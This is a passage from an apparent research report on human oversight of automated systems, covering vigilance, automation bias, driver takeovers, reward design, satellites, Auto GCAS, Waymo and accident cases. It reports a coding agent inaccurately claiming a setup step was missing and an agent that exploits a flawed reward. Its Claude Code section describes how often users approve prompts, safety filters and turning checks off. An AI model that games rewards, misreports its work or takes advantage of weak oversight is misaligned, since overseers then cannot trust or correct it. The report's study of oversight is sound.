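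Psychologists still disagree about whether operators catch fewer faults over time because they grow more reluctant to report them or because they get worse at telling them from ordinary events. Suppose each event on a display has a strength, which averages 0 for ordinary events and 2 for faults, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. An operator who reports everything above 1 catches 84 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 16 percent of ordinary events. If the operator grows more reluctant and reports only events above 1.5, these figures drop to 69 and 7 percent. If the operator instead gets worse at telling the two apart, so that faults seem to average only 1.5, the original threshold also catches 69 percent of faults, but false alarms stay at 16 percent. An instruction to report doubtful cases might correct reluctance, but it would not make the operator better at telling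 faults from ordinary events.

Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop looking part of the time. This would reduce both hits and false alarms and be hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say that explaining it remains a central problem.

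Real supervision may be harder than the tasks in these experiments. Three of the classic curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, while a reliable plant might have one serious fault a year. In another experiment they review, signals made up between 2 and 36 percent of events, and people detected a smaller proportion of them when they were rarer.

### Approving a machine's suggestions

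A person who must approve every action has more to do than one who only watches, but tends to agree with the machine even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to those 40 mammograms.

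| Radiologists | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion | Expected correct ratings out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40, so the two less experienced groups did worse than someone who accepted every suggestion would have, and the very experienced readers did barely better. These totals don't carry over to practice, because a hospital would probably not tolerate a system that was wrong three times in ten. But a more reliable system would give its users less reason to look for errors.

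AI explanations may not help much. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. These experiments suggest that people acting as Baum and Laux's human gate often let through outputs they should stop, at least when they see the machine's answer before forming their own opinion.

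### Taking over a moving car

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars that drive themselves but alert the driver to resume control when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's alert and the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal past 10 percent of its travel. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

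The average response time is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need, because a minority take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers in ten respond in 2 seconds and the tenth takes 9.2, the average is 2.72 seconds, but a four-second warning is 5.2 seconds too short for the tenth driver.

Drivers need more time after their first input to regain stable control. In two simulator experiments reported in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024), drivers took eight to ten seconds to stabilise their steering and speed after a takeover. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 82 metres in the average takeover time and another 240 to 300 metres while the driver stabilises it.

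Liang and colleagues found that takeover outcomes improve when the warning gives drivers more time than they need but get worse when it gives them much more, partly because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. This would require a model of the driver as well as the road, and some relevant traits are hard for a car to observe. *Highly automated driving*, a study of drivers' individual abilities, found that working memory was the main predictor of a successful takeover.

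### More automation, worse recovery

The pattern also appears outside driving. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2013) is a meta-analysis of 18 studies. Johnson (2025) summarises this research as showing that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. More automation can therefore look better when performance is averaged over routine operation, even if it makes rare failures harder to handle.

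Other researchers doubt that such results apply to complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that large technological systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, so nobody should deduce an operator's performance in a plant from experiments on simpler tasks. Findings on partly automated driving are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found a harmful effect on workload, while others found it about the same as in manual driving. These are good reasons not to quantify how much worse a control-room operator would recover, though they don't suggest that recovery is easier in a complex plant.

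Evidence from control rooms is less direct. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), who work for the French grid operator RTE, write that having operators "supervise everything" on dozens of screens no longer scales. They want an assistant to pick out the tasks that need attention and show only the information relevant to those tasks. They know the work well, but this is a position paper and does not test whether operators with such an assistant catch more problems.

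User studies have begun. AI4REALNET's publications on CORDIS include a 2025 evaluation of users' experience with an AI tool for grid congestion, and Project Bluebird has studied how air traffic controllers judge its agents' proposals. Operators may like a tool, or agree with its proposals, and still miss its mistakes. The radiology experiment tested for missed mistakes by planting errors, and a control-room study could do the same in a simulator.

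### Checking limits before use

Even if people are poor at live supervision, moving their work to an earlier stage helps only if they do the earlier work well. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with 62 people, some of them trained in *formal methods*, the mathematical techniques engineers use to specify and check systems. Each participant saw 30 game positions in which a team of robots had to reach a flag and bring it home without meeting an opponent. Each position came with a set of formal limits, and participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the limits would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

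Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among three answers. They tended to approve the limits, so they were usually right when the limits were sound and usually wrong when the limits allowed a loss. Their confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with them.

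The bias towards approval matters most for a safety envelope, because a supervisor reviews it to find the dangerous behaviour it still allows. It may help to have a program search for a plan that obeys the limits but loses, so that the supervisor judges one concrete failure instead of every possible plan.

People also have trouble writing limits. According to Siu and colleagues, earlier studies tested students and researchers who knew *temporal logic*, a language for rules about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. Participants showed many misconceptions when translating English into formulas, but did much better translating formulas into English. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that there is no safeguard against someone misunderstanding their own rule, because the software applies it as written.

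Better tools can help people write requirements more accurately. In *ViSpec* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015), students and people from industry drew requirements in a graphical tool that converted the drawings into formulas, and both groups were highly accurate. The robot game posed a different difficulty. A tool can help an engineer state that a drone must stay below 50 metres, but not decide whether that limit is enough to keep it safe.

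### Rewards that fit the test cases

Experts also make mistakes when they specify what a learning system should aim for. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent on a small grid. The agent had to eat as often as possible, but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The rewards had to work wherever the food and water were placed.

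Of the submitted reward functions, 83 percent were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and never eats would earn 0.5 at every step under this function, although each number looks sensible.

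Compared with staying by the water, an agent that travels to the food gains 0.5 points for each step it spends eating and loses 0.55 for each step it is thirsty on the way back. It has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. If the food is three steps away, the trip gains about 2 points on average. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61 percent chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives, and the trip loses about 1.5 points on average. At that distance, an agent that maximises its reward will stay by the water and starve.

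Booth and colleagues found that most participants had rated how good each situation was in isolation, whereas the agent adds up rewards over time. They also tested whether people had tuned their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried another that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm. Most participants were students working for an hour on an unfamiliar task, but trial and error is common in serious projects too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that for all eight publications whose authors described their process, the researchers had adjusted the reward by hand until the car learned to drive satisfactorily.

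Choosing the weights in a risk policy, such as those in Geisslinger and colleagues' driving planner, involves the same kind of judgement as choosing a reward, although a reward is not a safety envelope.

Neither Booth and colleagues nor Siu and colleagues included a group that controlled the agent live, so their results can't show whether people set limits better than they intervene. A wrong limit can affect every machine that uses it, whereas a radiologist's lapse affects one patient, but engineers can test a limit on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it. Booth and colleagues found the invalid rewards by testing them on all the layouts, which participants could in principle have done before submitting them.

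### A rule for taking back control

Supervisors can also decide in advance when they will step in. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a project that passes between an AI agent and a person who works with AI assistance, starting from the premise that one error may lead to others. In a log they examined, a coding agent tried to read a file at the wrong location after a search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen code containing that step.

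Their model is a *Hawkes process*, in which every incident temporarily raises the expected rate of further incidents. In a simple version, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ a·2^(−(t − tᵢ)/h)

where μ is the normal rate, a is the increase caused by each incident, tᵢ is the time of incident i and h is the time the increase takes to halve. Suppose μ is 0.2 incidents an hour, a is 1 and h is 20 minutes. Two incidents 20 minutes apart bring the rate to 0.2 + 0.5 + 1, or 1.7 an hour. After another quiet hour it is back below 0.4. A risk policy might call a person in when the rate exceeds 1.5 and return control when it drops below 0.4, so the person would take over after the second incident and work for about an hour.

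Yan and colleagues tested the prediction part on coding-agent logs that they had not used to fit the model. The logs covered 78 sessions and contained 52 incidents. Including the history of incidents improved the log likelihood of their timing by about 10, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 18. This is a modest gain, equivalent to multiplying the likelihood by an average of about 1.2 per incident. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because their incident labels are provisional and they had tried other versions of the model first.

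They tested the takeover policy itself only in simulation. It scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout, on a measure that combined quality, risk and cost. In simulations that started with the agent in charge, raising the strength with which incidents trigger one another from half to one and a half times its standard value increased the share of time under human control from 1 to 74 percent. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the share from 76 to 14 percent. A company's estimate of labour costs could therefore affect the amount of human control as much as its estimate of the danger.

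The simulation also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately and that checking makes further incidents less likely. It includes a penalty for switching, but the simulated supervisor does not tire or need ten minutes to understand the project. The experiments on vigilance and takeover suggest that these assumptions make human control look better than it would be in practice.

### Skill decay and drills

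A rule for handing control to a person is of little use if that person has forgotten how to do the work. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Bainbridge also observes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual control, may need the greatest investment in training. Suppose a plant needs manual control once every two years and has five teams of operators. Each team would face a real case about once a decade, so nearly all its practice would have to come from drills.

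The kind of drill operators need depends on the skill. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Operators who must diagnose a fault from how readings change over time need a simulator that reproduces those changes. They also need practice at solving unfamiliar problems, because unforeseen faults can't be simulated. A trainer can imitate an unforeseen fault by choosing a rare one that the trainees don't know about.

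Marot and colleagues also recommend regular training and manual problem-solving, because they expect grid operators who follow persuasive recommendations to lose their expertise gradually. Neither paper measures how quickly this happens or how often drills are needed to prevent it. *A-CPES* sensibly requires regular drills at its highest levels of autonomy, but a company would have to test its own operators to find out how often to hold them. It could, for example, lengthen the gap between drills only while unannounced tests show no loss of performance.

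### What practitioners expect

In March and April 2026, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking and aviation for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). Nearly all said people currently stay "in the loop", and many expected them to move to being "on the loop". A consultant on underwater vehicles wanted people in the loop at first, then released step by step as confidence grew. A defence practitioner said the law, not the technology, prevented this for lethal decisions.

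The consultant also described engineers who grew confident in a vehicle and extended its autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. The limit worked, but the company had neglected the slow loop for setting how much autonomy the vehicle should have.

Several interviewees worried about the skills needed to supervise AI. One at a bank said that employees who leave their core thinking to AI lose the ability to judge its output. Another said that senior engineers had become much more productive with AI, while juniors, who lack the understanding to check its work, had become less effective. If companies then hire fewer juniors, they may run out of people who can supervise the systems.

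The interviews can reveal concerns and practices that an experiment would miss. They can't show how common these are, because Bosch and colleagues chose participants for variety, partly through their own contacts. All 18 participants were senior, so their accounts of juniors' difficulties are second-hand. Expecting people to move from approving to supervising is also not evidence that they will supervise well.

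### Does distance destroy understanding?

Bainbridge's argument raises a serious objection to governing machines from the slow loop. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching alone doesn't replace this practice. A supervisor who only changes limits every few weeks may know the rules perfectly and still not recognise when the plant is behaving strangely.

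*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight can reveal patterns that are hard to notice in real time. For example, someone approving a loan every minute can't easily see that the software treats two groups differently, because the difference appears only across many decisions and they have no time to look for it. Analysts with a month of data can find it if they have time to study it.

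Both claims can be true, because the operator's feel for the present state matters for a takeover and aggregate data matter for revising a limit. But the people who write limits also need some of what operators know that never reaches the records, such as the sound of a failing fan. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Later limit setters could lack them too, which is a good reason to include the people who set limits in the drills.

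## Operating records of systems that act without approval

Some systems have acted for years without a person approving each action. Satellites steer around one another, fighter jets pull themselves out of dives, cars carry passengers through cities, and software agents edit code. Their operating records cover far more activity than any trial in a simulator or clinic. But the operator or manufacturer usually compiles these records, and nobody randomly assigned the work to systems or people.

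### Starlink's collision avoidance

SpaceX's Starlink satellites manoeuvre on their own when the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, far below the customary threshold of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX (2026) reported to the FCC, the US communications regulator, that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres and its second-generation satellites made 142,015 in the six months to the end of May 2026, or about 36 and 46 per satellite per year respectively. At ten minutes each, checking all of them would occupy about 33 full-time staff. The number alone therefore doesn't rule out human approval, but the reviewers would see more than 1,100 cases a day, almost all of them harmless.

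SpaceX's low threshold offers some protection against probability dilution. With a collision radius of 10 metres and tracking errors of 1,000 metres, the customary threshold would fail to flag any direct hits, while SpaceX's would fail to flag only 0.6 percent of them.

No threshold helps if the data about the other object are wrong. SpaceX reports that some operators upload no position forecasts for long periods. Others submit impossible ones, such as a path that dips back to Earth for a satellite in a stable circular orbit. Some understate their uncertainty, which can be worse than admitting to poor tracking. Suppose the predicted miss distance is 200 metres and the true position error is 141 metres, which gives a collision probability of 9 in 10,000. If the operator claims an error of 30 metres, the estimate falls below 1 in 10 billion and the Starlink satellite does not manoeuvre.

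SpaceX recorded 22 events in which a satellite did not reduce risk as much as intended, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. It attributes all of them to problems with outside data.

| Cause | First generation | Second generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistent radar tracking | 1 | 11 |
| Newly launched objects without adequate screening or forecasts | 3 | 2 |
| Poor or missing forecasts from another operator | 1 | 1 |
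| Outage of Space-Track, the site that distributes collision warnings | 1 | 2 |

One poorly tracked object with long booms caused five of the radar cases. The three launch cases in the first generation involved payloads from a Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket launched in December 2025. A SpaceX vice president quoted in *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* said that one payload from a Kinetica 1 launch that month passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite. As far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of satellites already in orbit. New objects can take from a day to several weeks to appear in the tracking catalogue.

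The filing also lists four satellites that SpaceX could no longer steer, three of which failed in June, after the reporting period. SpaceX suspects hardware faults in all four. It often agrees with other operators to divide responsibility for avoiding collisions by time. A satellite crossing Starlink's orbits moves first, well ahead of the encounter, and the Starlink satellite moves later if the risk is still too high. Each can then make up for the other's failure without the operators discussing every encounter.

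### What the manoeuvre counts leave open

Starlink made 24,410 manoeuvres from June to November 2023, according to *Starlink close encounters decrease despite ever-growing number of satellites*. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) reports an increase in manoeuvres from 50,666 to 144,404 between two consecutive half-years, the second ending in May 2025. SpaceX lowered its threshold for manoeuvring during the second period, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about orbital traffic from the increase, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*.

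The effect of a new threshold depends on tracking errors. Under the same formula for collision probability, a satellite manoeuvres if the estimated miss distance d satisfies

d² < 2σ²·ln(R² / 2σ²T)

where σ is the position error, R is the collision radius and T is the threshold. If traffic is even, the number of manoeuvres is proportional to the right-hand side. In late 2022 SpaceX used a threshold of 1 in 100,000. Lowering it to 3 in 10 million, with no change in traffic and an R of 10 metres, would multiply the manoeuvres by 1.6 if the errors were 100 metres and by 3.2 if they were 1,000 metres. Without knowing the errors, nobody outside the company can separate the stricter policy from the heavier traffic.

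The two most recent half-years are easier to compare because the threshold was the same in both. Alta Grove's *SpaceX* gives 148,696 manoeuvres for the half-year to November 2025, and the latest figure is 39 percent higher. The fleet grew much less, from more than 9,000 satellites to more than 10,000. But SpaceX planned to lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometres in 2026, which would change the traffic they encounter. It also uses unspecified criteria based on miss distance, which can trigger further manoeuvres.

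The filing reports no collisions, but this doesn't show how many manoeuvres were necessary. If the average collision probability was 1 in a million, the 207,152 manoeuvres prevented about 0.2 collisions, and the fleet would have had an 81 percent chance of avoiding any collision without them. If the average was 1 in 10,000, they prevented about 21. SpaceX doesn't publish the average. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international association for space safety, thinks satellites are often "dodging ghosts" because nobody can predict air drag accurately enough to tell real threats from false ones (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*).

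Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that a manoeuvre reduces the probability of a collision to about one in a million. Over a million manoeuvres, which Lewis expects Starlink to reach as early as June 2027, that means one expected collision, or a 63 percent chance of at least one. For the 355,848 manoeuvres in the year to May 2026, it means a 70 percent chance of no collision, so a year without one is consistent with his estimate.

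Unnecessary manoeuvres use propellant and make the satellite's path harder for others to forecast. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, objects that a threshold meant to measure risk can end up authorising manoeuvres without anyone having decided that it should. Oktenli would authorise small, reversible manoeuvres in advance but narrow the satellite's authority as its data get worse. This is sensible for a large change of orbit, but the satellite could need more authority to make a small dodge when data are poor, because a collision is then harder to rule out. Oktenli partly allows for this by letting the satellite carry out the safest response already authorised for poor data.

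### The F-16's last-moment recovery

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Lockheed Martin. The laboratory says the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead, and starts a recovery at the last instant. It returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude, according to Asia Times.

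The system has to estimate how much height a recovery will take. If an aircraft dives at angle γ and speed v, and can bend its path upwards with a steady acceleration a, it loses

h = v²·(1 − cos γ) / a

before it levels out. In one incident described by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, a student was in a 55-degree dive when an instructor in another aircraft began calling for a recovery. The system took over at 8,760 feet, at a speed of 652 knots, or 335 metres per second. With an upward acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity, the aircraft would need 1,200 metres, or 3,900 feet, to level out. It was losing roughly another 1,000 feet every second.

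The supervising instructor recognised the danger and called three times, about two seconds apart. Only the student could act on the calls, and the student did not respond. This is the clearest case in the operating records for letting a machine act without approval, because waiting for a person would probably have destroyed the aircraft.

Waiting until the last instant also helps Auto GCAS follow its designers' rule that it must not impede the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, but almost any pilot who was conscious and aware of the ground would pull up before Auto GCAS acted.

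Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. For the period before the system existed, DefenceTalk quotes a figure of 34 crashes of Air Force F-16s into the ground and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, or between two and three crashes a year.

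A save is more persuasive than an avoided satellite collision because investigators can reconstruct the dive and see how close the aircraft came to the ground. They must still judge what the pilot would have done without the system. Verger notes in *Popular Science* that after an activation in July 2020, it was at first unclear whether the system had saved the pilot.

The counts also don't give a failure rate. AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Twelve saves can't confirm this, since even 12 successes in 12 attempts would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 percent. A list of saves leaves out any equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. It also omits the flying hours needed to compare crash rates before and after the system was fitted. Some aircraft also flew without the system for years. According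 to Verger, the Air Force did not plan to start fitting it to more than 300 older F-16s with analogue flight controls until early 2022.

### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the largest crash comparison. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

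| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for both of them. Counting crashes would nearly halve the apparent human rate. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

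The human injury rate is also raised to account for the assumed 32 percent of crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would still be 74 percent. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't include this adjustment, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It therefore compares the cars with present traffic, which is mainly what a city needs to know when deciding whether to admit them. It doesn't show whether a passenger would be safer in a Waymo than with a careful driver. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The journal article *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*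 (2025) explains the method and applies it to 56.7 million miles.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the nonprofit Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile of the kind a person would typically report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The researchers used 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Although the analysis was independent, the raw data came from the companies, which report their own crashes under federal rules.

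Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) lists it as 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weaker result in San Francisco may reflect differences in what people report to the police. Waymo's own injury comparison supports that explanation but does not prove it. Among Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, it shows the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90 percent.

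Both analyses suggest that a car has less control over crashes that depend on how other people drive. The insurance institute found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40 percent less often. A car can keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but can't control how closely the driver behind follows.

### What remote staff decide

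Waymo's driverless cars can request help from remote staff, who might answer a question about an unusual scene while the car's software continues to drive. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that these staff do not steer. Some can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, though Waymo said it had used this only in training. Tesla told a US senator that its staff occasionally drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph, according to TechYes.

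According to Waymo, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for its 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. With one person for every 43 cars, staff can't be watching each car, but the ratio is little guide to how often the cars need help. If each request took one minute and staff were always busy, they could answer about 700,000 a week, or one every six miles. The true number could be far lower. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies and criticised their lack of transparency about this work. The companies did not disclose how often staff intervene.

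The crash comparisons therefore measure the cars and the remote staff together. They are good evidence that a company can operate without a driver who monitors the road continuously, but much weaker evidence that it can operate without remote staff who answer questions during the trip.

Crash rates also omit failures that don't involve a collision. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that keeping a car from crashing and keeping its riders safe are separate tasks. A passenger who falls ill in a car with no driver may need help even if the car drives perfectly.

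### Software agents and standing permissions

Users of software agents, unlike users of satellites and fighter jets, can approve each action, write rules that approve some actions in advance, or let the agent act without approval. The AI company Anthropic has published usage data for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers agent use in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Many people seem to move from approving actions to watching the agent and interrupting it, though the data can't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. Part of the trend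 may also arise because people who like the agent are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

By mid-2026 users had delegated still more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything, so users may think the envelope is much narrower than it is.

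When Claude Code asked for permission, users agreed 97 percent of the time. Even careful users could approve this often, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. Only 13.6 percent rejected it, and after 50 or more prompts the figure fell to about 5 percent. The exact rates may not apply to developers working on their own code, who have more to lose, but the decline matches laboratory research on vigilance.

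Users responded differently to whole plans, rejecting 39 percent of them. Plans come up less often than commands and give people something worth thinking about. People are also more likely to disagree with a plan over taste, so not every rejection indicates danger. Still, the contrast suggests people contribute more by judging the direction of the work than by approving each command.

Anthropic's automatic alternative to user approval is a safety filter, a separate model that blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. This fallback relies on users, who rarely refuse such requests but may read them more carefully when they appear only after repeated blocks. Anthropic began making the filter the default in August 2026 but still advises people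 to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Sandboxes set a firmer limit by isolating the agent's tools from anything it could damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who find this tedious may turn off the checks altogether, so a strict envelope can protect them less than a looser one they are willing to keep.

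To compare harm in real use, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic filter. These are shares of flagged sessions, and the order could be reversed across all sessions. For example, if the software flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automatic ones, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automatic ones. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and a model graded the harm. The figures are a reason to run a randomised comparison, which is still needed to establish which mode is safer.

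### How far a good record extends

Waymo's cars had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with the 58 expected from human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, which is still far below 58. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to show a difference in deaths alone.

Such a result applies to the conditions in which the machine ran. Waymo's comparison includes almost no snow and no freeways. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in good weather and 20 on ice, and that ice covers 5 percent of their miles. Their overall rate is 2.9. A machine that drives only in good weather, with the same crash rate as people in those conditions, would look 31 percent safer. Waymo avoids most of this error by taking its human data from the same places. The error would return if someone used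 the result to predict crashes in a city with icy winters, or if a company suspended its service in storms while people kept driving.

The software changes too. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases to get enough data, so the record partly covers versions that are no longer in use. An average over several years could hide the fact that a recent release is worse than the one before it.

The records also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government and publishes the data behind its comparison, which let the insurance institute do its own analysis. SpaceX volunteered to report its manoeuvres and complains that few other operators have to report theirs. A company that reports openly can look more dangerous than one that reports nothing. Outsiders can't inspect the private sessions behind Anthropic's figures.

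Rare events remain the hardest to assess. If none of the 355,848 Starlink manoeuvres in the year to May 2026 ended in a collision, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 8 collisions per million manoeuvres, eight times the residual risk that Lewis considers a serious problem. The rule also assumes that events are independent, but machines that share software or data can fail together. One Space-Track outage can delay warnings for many satellites, and one power cut can strand many robotaxis. Millions of uneventful miles driven by separate cars are therefore little evidence about the risk of a fault that would affect the whole fleet at once.

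## What accident investigations found

Counts of crashes and manoeuvres can show how often a system fails, but rarely why. Investigators can reconstruct a single accident and trace it to a particular setting, sensor or decision.

Safety engineers analyse accidents with a method called STAMP, which treats an accident as a loss of control in which a system leaves its safety limits, sometimes even though every component works as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes by whether they arise in the controller's rules, its model of the process, the process itself, or the sensors, actuators and delays. The table sorts five accidents in a similar way and adds the slow loop, in which people could have corrected the other problems.

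| Accident | Limit | Model or sensor | Response policy | Slow loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No software enforced the position limit | The software lost track of filled orders | No plan for shutting down | Unused code stayed on the servers for years |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | No cap on repeated commands | One faulty sensor | Pilots had to react within seconds | The aircraft kept flying after the first crash |
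| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Criteria for a "missile" were too broad | Identification of friendly aircraft failed | Fire quickly in self-defence | Rules for heavy missile attack stayed in force |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Operating limit too close to disconnection settings | Operators couldn't see the voltage at many plants | Manual switching | A new voltage rule was awaiting approval |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | No cap on the number of cars waiting for help | Cars lacked information about the wider outage | Each car stopped and asked | A rule from early deployment remained in use |

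### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

Knight Capital was an American broker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the firm's failure of 1 August 2012 in a 2013 order against it. A technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. That server kept sending small orders because the old function no longer registered when a customer's order was complete.

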